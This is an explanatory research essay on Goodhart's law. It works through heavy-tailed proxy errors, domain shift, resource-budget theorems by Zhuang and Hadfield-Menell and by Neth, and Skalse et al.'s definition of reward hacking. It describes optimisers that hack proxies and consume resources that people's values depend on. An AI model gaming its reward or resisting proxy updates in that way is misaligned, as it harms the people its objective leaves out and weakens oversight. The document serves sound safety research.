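Selecting for high U can lower V below its starting level only if the error depends on V, and many dependent errors are harmless. The dangerous case is when U rises and falls with V across ordinary outcomes, which is why people adopt it as a proxy, but V is low among the rare outcomes with the very highest U. A correlation measured on ordinary outcomes can't rule this out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that such a correlation does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target, but also that the gap between the two does not make every proxy harmful.

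### Why the bell curve never turns

A common reassurance about proxies, and the one from which *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets out, assumes that the proxy and the goal follow a joint normal distribution. Let V and X be jointly normal with mean zero, and write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of X and c for their covariance. Then

E[V | U = t] = t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance of U and V, and the denominator is the variance of U. Mean V is therefore a straight line in t, with no turning point. It rises indefinitely if the proxy is positively correlated with V, and falls from the first step if a + c is negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, each extra unit of U lowers mean V by a quarter of a unit, but anyone with a modest sample could see that this proxy was bad before using it.

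*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the earlier tail results to errors that depend on V, starting with this normal case. It assumes that a exceeds b. Since the size of c cannot exceed √(ab), a + c is then positive, which rules out the only harmful case. V then goes to infinity, while the correlation between U and V among the selected outcomes shrinks to zero. The correlation shrinks because a normal tail is so thin that nearly all outcomes above a high threshold lie just above it, and such small differences in U explain little of the variation in V.

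They call this result benign, and it is one of four outcomes that they define by what happens as the threshold on U rises.

| Outcome | Correlation of U and V above the threshold | Mean V above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Any | Falls to its minimum |

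"Strong" has a much stricter meaning here than in El-Mhamdi's earlier paper with Hoang, where it meant a negative correlation. The weak category includes cases where V levels off above its starting value, returns to it, or settles far below it, so a proxy can do serious harm and still count as weak.

The same paper reports that a negative covariance between error and value raises V at any given level of U. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, mean V at U = t is 0.8t when c = 0 and 1.33t when c = −0.4. But a negative covariance also reduces the spread of U, so reaching a given t takes more selection. Among the top 1% by U, mean V is 2.38 in both cases.

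### Errors that grow as value falls

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example V does turn. V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. The error is at least η, and it tends to be larger when V is small. In the simplest version (b = 2 in the paper, where b now sets how fast the error's tail falls), the chance that the error exceeds x when V = v is

exp(−v(x/η − 1)), for x above η.

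The density of V at v is exp(−v), and multiplying it by the chance given above that the error exceeds m gives exp(−vm/η). Integrating over v gives η/m, the total chance that the error exceeds m. Dividing by that total gives the distribution of V among these outcomes, which is again exponential, with mean η/m. With η = 1, one draw in a hundred has an error above 100, and V averages 0.01 among those draws, compared with 1 across all draws. Selecting for high U instead of high error gives nearly the same result at high thresholds, because almost all of a very high U is error.

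A small η makes the proxy look good at first, because the error is then small for typical values of V. Numerical integration with η = 0.1 gives a mean V of about 2.4 among the top 9% of outcomes by U. The mean is back to its starting value of 1 among the top 2%, and is 0.06 among the top 1%. Someone who checked the top tenth and found that V had more than doubled would have little reason to expect the later fall.

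Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that, at a fixed threshold, V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because mean V shrinks like (η/m)^(b−1) and a larger b means a lighter tail. But the proportion of outcomes that pass the threshold shrinks at the same rate, so at high thresholds the top fraction α has a mean V of about α whatever b is. The damage in this example comes from the relationship between the error and V, and b only changes the values of U at which it appears.

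V cannot fall below 0 in this example, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang give another in which it has no lower bound. Their V is never positive, and its distance below zero is exponential with mean 1. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of V, so U and V are positively correlated. But the error has a power-law tail whose exponent is 3 + 1/(1 − v) when V = v, which makes the tail slightly heavier for worse outcomes. As the threshold m rises, this difference eventually outweighs the rarity of very bad outcomes, and mean V goes to minus infinity.

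Mean V falls extremely slowly, roughly like −√(ln m). If the error and V have the same standard deviation, a threshold of a million lowers mean V from −1 at the start to around −3.5, and fewer than one draw in 10^20 would pass it. The theorem shows that an unbiased error of fixed variance gives no protection in principle, but no real optimiser selects that strongly from a fixed distribution.

### Skill and consumption

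An invented model shows a reversal at more ordinary levels of selection. An agent's score depends on its skill, s, and on how much it consumes of things that other people need, c, both measured from their averages. Skill and consumption are independent. Both raise the score, but people benefit only from the skill and bear the cost of the consumption:

U = s + c and V = s − c.

If s has variance 1 and c has variance 0.25, then U and V each have variance 1.25, and their covariance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Their correlation is therefore 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6, which would be respectable for a real performance measure.

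If s and c are both normal, the mean of V given U = t is 0.6t, which rises without limit as t grows. If c instead follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and both variances stay the same, the correlation is still 0.6, but the chance of consumption above x falls off like 1/x³.

| Outcomes kept, by U | Mean V, normal consumption | Mean V, heavy-tailed consumption |
|---|---|---|
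| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.3 | −2.1 |
| Top one in 10,000 | 2.7 | −8.9 |

With heavy-tailed consumption, mean V peaks at about 1.3 when selection keeps roughly the top 3% of outcomes. It falls below its starting level at about the top 0.3% and keeps falling. At high thresholds, almost every outcome that passes does so because of enormous consumption, while skill returns to its average. In a cubic tail, values above a threshold t average 1.5t, so mean V ends up near −1.5t and falls without limit as t rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this property of power laws in their proofs.

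Two proxies with the same correlation and the same variances can therefore lead to opposite results, even though the two columns are nearly identical up to the top 10%. Correlation measures how well a straight line fits the bulk of the outcomes, but an optimiser picks outcomes from the extremes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb based on correlation, for independent errors with thick tails. If the correlation is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.6, any selection can be counter-productive. Yet selecting the top tenth helps in both versions of the skill model, so the rule is far too strict as a guide to whether V will end below its starting level.

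The heavy tail of c does harm only because skill, s, has a lighter tail. If s follows the same t distribution as c, scaled to variance 1, its tail is eight times as thick. A very high score then comes from skill eight times in nine, and V rises without limit, at about 1.17t.

The effect of optimising a proxy depends on how V and the error X are related, as well as on their tails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which argues for a limit on how hard AI companies optimise general-purpose systems, concludes from papers by El-Mhamdi and his co-authors that everything depends on comparing the two tails, though it acknowledges that those papers prove their results only for particular families of distributions. The skill model with heavy-tailed consumption counts against this conclusion. The error there is 2c, and its tail is eight times as thick as the upper tail of V, which comes from cases of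 very low consumption. If we kept these two distributions but made V and X independent, one very high U in nine would come from V, and mean V would rise like t/6. With the actual dependence, mean V falls like −1.5t.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* also argues that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This is a good reason to expect large errors somewhere, but whether V falls depends on what else is true of the outcomes where they occur. The paper's claim that nobody can tell in advance which case applies is better supported, since finding out would require measuring V among extreme, rare outcomes.

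### High scores from a different domain

Vanessa Kosoy objected to adding noise to V. She thought people usually worry about proxies because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. U approximates V well in the ordinary domain, where people chose it, but elsewhere the two may be unrelated or opposed. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy humans, but not in a world where inanimate facsimiles of humans far outnumber real ones. An expert judge usually forms a sound opinion of a research proposal, but perhaps not of one containing superhumanly clever manipulation. Kosoy did not expect such errors to behave at all like independent random noise.

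A second invented example shows how little of the other domain it takes. In 9,999 outcomes out of 10,000, U equals V exactly, and V is standard normal. The remaining outcome is a facsimile, with U = 5 and V = −5. The overall correlation between U and V is 0.995. Among outcomes with U of at least 2, mean V is 2.3, and with U of at least 3 it is 2.7. With U of at least 4, which about one outcome in 7,600 achieves, it is −2.8. There is no heavy tail anywhere in this example, since the error is always either 0 or 10. The facsimiles take over because good outcomes with scores that high are even rarer than facsimiles. (If the threshold goes above 5 they drop out again and V recovers, so lasting harm requires facsimiles whose scores reach as high as the optimiser can push.)

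This supports Kosoy's criticism of independence, but it doesn't require giving up the equation U = V + X, which can describe a change of domain as one kind of dependence between X and V. However, we can't use the equation to work out which domains exist or how often an optimiser will reach them.

One of the post's authors replied that similar theorems might hold under weaker assumptions, for example if the error had a light enough tail at every value of V. An exercise from the same series of posts tests a version of this idea. V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. The evaluator is therefore unbiased everywhere and perfectly accurate about very good and very bad outcomes. The exercise's author thought that mean V would return to its starting level of 0 as the threshold rises.

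The limit appears to be 1 instead. For an outcome with V = v in the noisy range, the chance of reaching a high threshold t is roughly proportional to

exp(−(t − v)²/8) = exp(−t²/8) · exp(tv/4) · exp(−v²/8).

The first factor is the same for every v, and the last hardly varies between −1 and 1. The middle factor increases with v, and does so more steeply as t grows. At t = 40, an outcome with v = 1 is about 20,000 times as likely to pass as one with v = 0. Outcomes outside the noisy range pass only if V itself reaches t, which is much rarer still. The selected outcomes therefore concentrate towards the upper edge of the noisy range. Mean V dips to about 0.3 near t = 4, then climbs to about 0.6 at t = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100.

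If the error had variance 4 at every value of V, mean V would grow without limit, but here it gets stuck at 1. Making the evaluator more accurate about the best outcomes has made the result worse, because those outcomes no longer benefit from lucky overestimates. Mean V still never falls below its starting level.

Moving the noisy range produces a proxy that tracks value at first and then turns against it. Suppose the evaluator is accurate except when V lies between −2 and −1, where its error again has mean zero and variance 4. U and V then have a correlation of 0.8. Mean V is 0 without selection, 1.6 among the top 3% by U, 0.5 among the top 0.3%, and about −1 among the top one in 1,800. At higher thresholds it dips a little lower before settling at −1.

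An evaluator may plausibly be noisier about bad outcomes, since strange outputs are often both worse than ordinary ones and harder to judge. The example also limits what we can conclude from the joint normal case. Majka and El-Mhamdi state in general terms that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed. Both are light-tailed here, yet V ends below its starting level because of the dependence, when it would otherwise grow for ever.

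### Where the trade-offs begin

The blog post *Constructing Goodhart* describes a more ordinary change of domain, one that most organisations go through. It uses the old story of Soviet nail factories that planners judged by the number of nails they made, and which made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines changes only the number, so the count is a good proxy for that decision. Changing the mould also affects size, and a smaller mould makes more nails but worse ones.

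Even so, increasing the nail count would probably do no harm at first in a factory with a randomly chosen mould. The mould is as likely to be too big as too small, and if it makes giant useless nails, shrinking it improves both their number and their size. The post argues that real factories rarely start with such easy improvements available, because managers readily agree to any change that improves one measure without hurting another. Once they have made all of those changes, the factory is at a *Pareto optimum*, where no measure can improve unless another gets worse, so any further increase in the count makes something else worse. The first few increases may still be worthwhile if the factory has put too much emphasis on quality, but eventually they do more harm than good.

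A comment under the post reduces this to two quantities, much like Neth's example of happiness and beauty. Let the true value be V = x + y, let the proxy be x, and let the available points be those with x² + y² ≤ 2. Inside the disc, x can grow while y stays the same, so V grows too, but on the edge, increasing x means reducing y. V is highest at x = y = 1, where it is 2, but maximising x leads to x = √2 and y = 0, where V is about 1.41.

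Someone who starts at the best point therefore loses by maximising x. But if outcomes are spread evenly over the disc, y averages zero at every value of x, so mean V equals x, and selecting for higher x raises mean V all the way to the edge. Statistical models that start from a random draw therefore tend to miss this kind of harm, which falls on people who had already arranged things well.

*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (Fronsdal, 2024) describes the turn geometrically for a system that learns in small steps. At any moment, changing the system's parameters in one direction would raise U fastest, and changing them in another would raise V fastest. A small enough step in the first direction also raises V if the angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees, but lowers V if the angle is above 90 degrees. Fronsdal trained a small neural network on ten noisy data points, using its fit to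 those points as the proxy and its accuracy on new data as the goal. The angle started below 90 degrees and passed it after about ten rounds of training, when accuracy on new data began to fall. After twenty rounds, the angle hovered just above 90 degrees.

When the angle passes 90 degrees, V may still be well above its starting level. Whether it later falls below that level depends partly on how far the optimiser can go. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an agent of limited capability can raise V above its present level by optimising the same proxy that would lead a highly capable agent to push V far below it.

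## Why would an optimiser use up resources its objective leaves out?

When resources are limited, moving them from a feature that U omits to one that it includes could raise U. A thorough optimiser will therefore leave nothing for the omitted feature, however much people care about it. This is one explanation for the harmful dependence in the skill and consumption model, where the highest scores came from agents that consumed what other people needed.

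This worry predates the mathematics. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace it to Omohundro, who argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to amass computing power and other resources. The side effects could then be harmful even if the goals were not. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found such arguments compelling but mostly philosophical. The reader who commented on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called the same danger the "use-our-atoms sense" of making V worse.

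### A world on a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by a list of L numbers, which we call features. The model has four parts.

- Each feature i has a lower bound, b_i, below which it cannot go.
- A cost function C determines which states are affordable, namely those with C(s) ≤ 0. C is continuous, and raising any feature raises it.
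- V is also continuous and also rises with every feature, so each feature is something people want more of.
- U depends on only some of the features. It is continuous and rises with each feature it depends on. The rest are the unmentioned features.

The optimiser moves through affordable states by any route it likes, as long as U approaches the highest affordable value.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers give the system a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality. In the paper's simulation, V rises, levels off and then falls.

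For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which uses the whole budget and makes V equal to 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, V rises to its maximum of 20, when all four features are at 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point, so the system keeps shifting resources until the proxy reaches its maximum of about 14.1. Revenue and engagement are then about 7.1 each, the other two features are zero, and V has fallen to about 14.1.

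The two unmentioned features end at zero, which is an instance of the model's basic theorem. Suppose the optimiser settles on a state s that maximises U, and some unmentioned feature k is still above its lower bound there.

1. Lower k by a small amount ε, small enough to keep it above b_k.
2. C rises with every feature, so lowering k brings the cost below zero and frees part of the budget.
3. U does not depend on k, so U stays the same.
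4. C is continuous, so the freed budget is enough to raise some mentioned feature j by a small amount δ.
5. U rises with j, so the new state is affordable and has a higher U than s.

This contradicts the assumption that s maximises U, so every unmentioned feature must be at its lower bound wherever the optimiser settles. Rohin Shah makes the same point in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, writing that the optimiser takes any resources that supported a forgotten feature and uses them for something else.

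The proof does not use V, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy that people chose only because it was correlated with what they wanted. If V is x, and U is another feature, y, that used to be correlated with x, then maximising y drives x to its lower bound. Competition for the same budget can therefore explain why a correlation disappears when the proxy is optimised.

The theorem alone does not establish that optimising the proxy does harm, because V plays no part in the proof. In an example from Neth, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is V = x + 2y and the proxy is U = y. A unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x but adds twice as much to V, so maximising the proxy also maximises V by putting the whole budget into y. If we keep V and the budget but make x the proxy, with both lower bounds at zero, the optimiser ends at x = 5 and y = 0, where V is 5.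 Starting from x = y = 2, this lowers V from 6 to 5.

### Two goods and one corner

Neth's example of happiness and beauty, with V = x + y and x as the proxy, fits this model. The budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and both lower bounds are zero. Suppose the optimiser first raises x as far as it can without lowering y, and then lowers y as needed to raise x further.

| Stage | Starting from (3, 3) | V | Starting from (2, 2) | V |
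|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 6 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Budget fully spent | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| y down to 2 | (4, 2) | 6 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| y down to 1 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| y down to 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Each unit of y given up adds less to x than the one before. The second-last unit adds 0.17, and the last adds less than 0.08. U still rises at every step, so the optimiser keeps trading y for x. Both columns show overoptimisation, since V peaks and then falls in each. Only the run from (3, 3) ends with V below its starting value, because the run from (2, 2) began with more than half of its budget unused.

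### How far V can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns how bad the end point can be. It uses a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. If the lower bounds are ignored, the set of states that are within budget and have V of at least v must be closed and bounded for every level v. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings V below v.

According to the theorem, Compactness is equivalent to this condition: for every level v, every permitted proxy U and every feature k that U leaves out, maximising U eventually brings V down to v or lower if k's lower bound is low enough.

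Compactness leads to harm because it guarantees that, among the feasible states where V is at least some level v, one has the highest U. If k's value in that state is above its lower bound, the optimiser can repeat the exchange from the basic theorem, giving up a little of k to raise a mentioned feature. This produces a feasible state with a higher U than any feasible state where V is at least v. As the optimiser approaches the overall maximum of U, it passes the highest U possible with V at least v, and from then on V must be below v.

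In the two-good example, let y's lower bound be b instead of zero. Maximising x now leads to

V = b + log₂(20 − 2^b).

This is 4.25 when b is 0, 2.30 when b is −2, and −5.68 when b is −10. As b falls from 0 to −10, x rises by about 0.07 and y falls by 10. Even the person who began at (2, 2) ends up worse off once b is below about −0.26.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason Compactness holds. The paper proves that it holds if the value gained per unit of budget never increases as a feature grows and eventually shrinks to zero. The proof also requires V and C to be sums of separate terms, one for each feature, and the cost of every feature to rise at or above some fixed rate.

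One of Neth's two criticisms of using Compactness to explain why proxies fail is that the condition is too weak. It guarantees harm only where lower bounds are low enough, and in the real world they might not be. The example starting from (2, 2) satisfies Compactness, yet true utility ends higher than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves give sufficiently low lower bounds as one of the theorem's two key criteria.

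Compactness is also too strong, because no V with a floor can satisfy it. If V never goes below some number, every state within budget has V of at least that number. Ignoring the lower bounds, the states within budget stretch down without end, so the set is not compact. But a proxy can still fail when V has a floor. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that squeezes its values between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, the best state is still at x = y = 3.32, and maximising x still ends in the same corner, yet Compactness fails. Leaving the ranking unchanged can hardly make a proxy safe, so Compactness must depend on something other than whether the proxy does harm.

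Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the recommender system's losses to their main theorem, but the sum of squares rises with a feature only while that feature is positive. Below zero, lowering a feature uses up budget instead of freeing it, so an optimiser would stop at zero however low the bounds were. If the proxy is the sum of two features, V ends at 14.1 whichever two the designers pick, which is a loss only if V started higher.

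### Balance

Neth therefore replaces Compactness with two conditions about how much the unmentioned features matter. *Minimal Balance* requires that every feasible state that maximises V has at least one unmentioned feature above its lower bound. Maximising U puts all of these features at their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it never maximises V. The two-good example meets the condition because y is 3.32, above its lower bound, in the best state.

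Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed sum. The proxy's optimum corresponds to a division that suits some of the people, and a division that is good for everyone would not normally leave all the others with nothing. The condition can fail when the features the proxy omits add little to V for the resources they use. If x costs eight times as much as in the two-good example and y counts double in V, the best state has x at zero, and optimising a proxy that ignores x leads to that state. Compactness also holds in this case, so it does not imply Minimal Balance.

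*Actual Balance* compares outcomes with the status quo. It requires a feature that U leaves out and that starts above its lower bound. Every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound must also have a lower V than the starting state, however good its other features are. Maximising U takes the feature to its lower bound, so V ends below where it began and the actual proxy loss is positive.

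This condition holds at only one of the two starting points in the example. With y at zero, V can be at most 4.25. That is less than the 6 at (3, 3), so Actual Balance holds there, but more than the 4 at (2, 2), so it fails there.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The basic theorem supplies the mathematics, which leaves the factual claim that no amount of the things U counts could make up for losing some particular thing it leaves out. I think this is an advantage, because people can argue about such a claim case by case. It is hard to deny for breathable air. For the academic department, the claim would be that no number of papers could make up for their having no significance, and Neth finds that plausible too.

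The condition is stricter than necessary when the proxy leaves out several features. In the recommender example, where V starts at 16, the system could lose all of either content diversity or well-being and still reach a V of 17.3 by spreading the budget over the other three features. Actual Balance therefore fails, yet maximising the proxy lowers V to 14.1 because both features are lost together. It would be enough to require that the starting state have a higher V than every feasible state in which *all* the omitted features are at their lower bounds.

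Neither condition determines how soon the harm arrives. Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run, and that V might rise for a long time before falling or fall from the first step. The results also use the status quo as the starting level, so someone who cares about the baseline value would need to make a further comparison.

### What if everything can improve at once?

The obvious objection to the model is that it assumes trade-offs from the outset. Since C rises with every feature, once the budget is spent, raising one feature means lowering another, so U and V are bound to conflict. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS raised a version of this point in the reports it published as *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), writing that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real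 reinforcement learning problem. The reviewer also restated the main theorem in a sentence that is nearly a tautology, and was torn about whether it was good or bad that this could be done.

The model allows slack, though the complaint would be right about a world without it. Starting from (2, 2), x can double while y stays the same. Starting this low also makes a final loss less likely, although the optimiser still goes on to the same corner.

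A more serious possibility is that the optimiser enlarges the budget. If the limit in the two-good example were 65 instead of 20, maximising x would raise it to 6 and reduce y to zero, leaving V at 6, the same as at (3, 3). With any larger limit, V would end higher than it started. Growth can therefore offset the harm of optimising a proxy when enough of one good makes up for the absence of another, but not when V depends on something irreplaceable, such as food, which people need however many paperclips they have.

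The model also assumes that lowering an unmentioned feature always frees something the optimiser can use, which fails when U depends on the feature indirectly. Suppose a farm's proxy is its output, x, and the unmentioned feature is its soil fertility, y. The farm has a budget of x + y ≤ 10, and output cannot exceed 2y. Maximising output leaves fertility at about 3.3, because either more or less fertility would reduce output. If a new fertiliser can replace soil fertility without using any of the budget, the second limit disappears and maximising output reduces fertility to zero.

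So a weaker form of the theorem's conclusion holds without its assumptions about cost. When U is at its maximum, the optimiser can no longer trade a feature that U omits for one that U includes. Each omitted feature must be at its lower bound, be useful to U as it is, or contain nothing that the optimiser can put to another use.

How many features fall into the last two groups depends on what the optimiser can do. A real agent's action usually changes many features at once. Among the states that are easy to reach, many of the things people value rise and fall together, so a weak optimiser that improves some of them tends to improve others. Improving some without the others takes skill, and it takes more skill when the proxy includes more features. This is a reason for optimism about modest systems with fairly complete proxies, but also a reason to expect the same proxy to become less safe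 as the system using it becomes more capable, unless people improve the proxy at least as fast.

In 2020, another NeurIPS reviewer rejected the whole set-up because it assumes an agent that can perform arbitrary tasks, which no system could do at the time. This limited where the theorem applied then, but the objection weakens as systems become more general.

### Is an arbitrary quantity as likely to rise as to fall?

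One argument is that optimising U should have no tendency to lower V. Suppose a machine maximises the number of paperclips, and let Q be a quantity unrelated to paperclips, such as the number of grey pebbles on a certain beach minus the number of white ones. If making paperclips tended to lower Q, it would tend to raise −Q, the number of white pebbles minus the number of grey ones. But −Q is exactly as arbitrary as Q, so by symmetry the expected change in an arbitrary quantity is zero, and harm to V should be no more likely than benefit.

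The argument is sound for arbitrary quantities, but V is not arbitrary. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have been acting on the world long before anyone deploys a robot in it, so its state is already optimised for what they want, and action is more likely to spoil that state than inaction is.

In an invented example, a building has 100 switches, and V is the number set the way people prefer. People have already set 90 correctly. A machine pursuing its own objective then resets 50 switches to positions unrelated to what people want. About 45 of those 50 were right before and about 25 are right afterwards, so V falls from 90 to 70 on average. If the machine resets all 100, V falls to 50 on average. For an arbitrary list of positions that nobody prefers, the expected number of matches is 50 both before and after,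 as the symmetry argument predicts. The reply also has a limit, because if people had set only 30 switches correctly, resetting all 100 would raise V to 50 on average.

Random interference can bring V down only to the level of a world arranged without regard to people, which is similar to the orthogonal value of Marklund and colleagues. In the budget model, V can fall lower. Suppose that each switch draws power in its preferred position, and that the machine can use that power. The machine then turns every switch to the wrong position, and V falls to zero. The symmetry between Q and −Q breaks here for a different reason, which is that having more of a valued feature uses up resources and having less of it releases them. Forests, farmland, clean air and quiet fit this description, since keeping them means forgoing cheaper ways of producing other things.

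Shah and colleagues also tested whether an algorithm can infer a person's preferences from the state of a room. They told a simulated robot to go to a purple door and didn't mention a vase in its path. A person called Alice had already crossed the room and left the vase intact. The algorithm compared what Alice would probably have done under different preferences, inferred that she disliked broken vases, and sent the robot around the vase. In a second room, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether she cared about it or not, so the algorithm inferred almost nothing and the robot broke it. The researchers supplied the rules of these small worlds and the relevant features by hand.

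The second room suggests that the starting state can be good in ways nobody worked for. V can then fall just as far, but the state contains no evidence of past effort that could alert the optimiser to the possible loss.

### Changing the proxy along the way

If a fixed proxy eventually does harm, people could replace it before that happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out how, using a quantity they call the *sensitivity* of a feature:

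sensitivity of i = (rate at which V rises with i) / (rate at which C rises with i).

This is roughly how much V rises when a little extra budget is spent on feature i. At (4, 2) in the two-good example, the sensitivity of y is four times that of x, because increasing x now takes more of the budget. Optimising a proxy consisting of y alone therefore helps at first. It moves budget from x to y, and V rises from 6 to 6.64 as the state moves from (4, 2) to (3.32, 3.32), where the two sensitivities are equal. If nobody changes the proxy there, the optimiser continues to the opposite corner, where x is zero, and V falls to 4.25.

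With more features, the rule is to include the most sensitive ones in the proxy and leave out the rest. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the paper's supplement, describes this as choosing which features to put resources into and which to take them from. An optimiser can take resources from any feature left out of the proxy, so people should leave out the features whose reduction would do the least harm.

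The paper proves that, close enough to the current state, raising such a proxy raises V. The proof assumes an *efficient* optimiser, one that changes no feature more than its gain in U requires. Without that assumption, an optimiser could ruin a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. Switching it off immediately would then be the only guarantee against the worst case, and would gain nothing.

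People must repeat this step at regular intervals, checking the state, recalculating the sensitivities and issuing a new proxy. The optimiser must therefore not change the world faster than they can respond, and it must not interfere with the updates. The small gains stop once the most sensitive features that the proxy can hold are no more sensitive than the next most sensitive one.

To reach the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require the optimiser to hold constant every feature the proxy omits. The proxy at each stage then contains only the most sensitive and the least sensitive feature. The optimiser moves resources from the least sensitive feature, where they do the least good, to the most sensitive, where they do the most, until all the sensitivities are equal and no transfer can help. Besides Compactness, this result requires V to be concave (diminishing returns) and C to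 be convex (so that any mix of two feasible states is also feasible).

All of this depends on information that people lacked when they settled for a proxy. To calculate a sensitivity, one must know how V responds to that feature. To find the highest and lowest sensitivities, one must know this for every feature, including those that are hard to measure or that nobody has thought of. As Neth notes, it is unclear why anyone who could measure all the features would use a proxy at all. A third reviewer for NeurIPS made the same criticism, adding that the calculation requires the cost function, which would be difficult to obtain in a complex environment. The academic department, for example, would have to know how much research success an extra hour spent on originality would bring, compared with an hour spent on anything else.

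People might need to know somewhat less. If the proxy contains a single feature, the local guarantee requires knowing only that this feature currently gives the most value for the resources it uses, not how much. A head of department may be able to tell that the department most lacks originality without being able to put a number on it. But the most sensitive feature could still be one that nobody has thought of, and the optimiser would then take resources from it, among others.

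Holding the unmentioned features constant also takes effort in a world that changes by itself. The reviewer gives the example of a growing tree whose height is not part of the proxy. The agent would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. Designers of impact measures have met the same difficulty.

Neth considers a less demanding version, in which people know only whether V is going up or down. They let the optimiser run, stop it when V starts to fall, and try to build a better proxy. This may not reach the best state, and V may fall from the first step, but stopping promptly keeps the loss small. The method still requires people to notice a fall in something they cannot measure directly. The effects of optimisation may appear only after a delay, and V may be falling for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, even though optimising the proxy is helping.

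## Can any fixed proxy stay safe under unlimited optimisation?

Replacing a proxy whenever it starts to do harm works only if people can keep track of V. If they can't, they need a proxy that stays safe however hard the agent optimises it. V itself is such a proxy, and so is any U that differs from V by at most a small amount B at every outcome the agent could reach. At worst, U understates the value of the best outcome by B and overstates the value of the chosen outcome by B, so V ends within 2B of the best achievable. It is unclear whether people who lack a usable description of V could ever write down such a proxy.

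### Hackable proxies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy U *hackable* if switching from one available policy to another can raise U while lowering the true goal V, and *unhackable* otherwise.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward V is the number of clean rooms. If the proxy U counts only the attic and the bedroom, any change that raises U means at least one more of those two rooms is clean. The only room that can be lost in exchange is the kitchen, so V never falls and the proxy is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because if the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic, U rises from 0 to 1 while V falls from 2 to 1.

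Ignoring differences between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

These cases are safe only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If it can also choose at random, the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is no longer safe. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic four times in ten scores 0.4 on the proxy U and 1.4 on the true goal V. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic five times in ten, U rises to 0.5 and V falls to 0.5. Random choice lets U rise by any amount, however small, so the gain can be too small to make up for losing a whole room.

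### Why randomness removes the safe cases

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. The proof uses a policy's *discounted visit counts*, which are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state, with later times counting for less. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the visit count. The return is therefore linear in the visit counts for both U and V, however complicated the environment is.

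Policies with equal V therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts, and so do policies with equal U. If a policy gives every action some chance in every state, small changes to it can move the visit counts in any direction that the environment allows. If the two flat surfaces through such a policy cross at an angle, some small change raises one of U and V and lowers the other, which makes the proxy hackable. This can be avoided only if the surfaces coincide. U and V then rank all policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders, and opposite orders are hackable too.

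So if neither U nor V is constant, U is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as V does. The paper's abstract omits the case of identical rankings, but the theorem includes it. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call the requirement "clearly too restrictive". Considering only competent policies does not relax it, because the proof needs only a small region in which policies can be varied in every direction. The set of all policies whose U is within any given margin of the maximum, however narrow, contains such a region.

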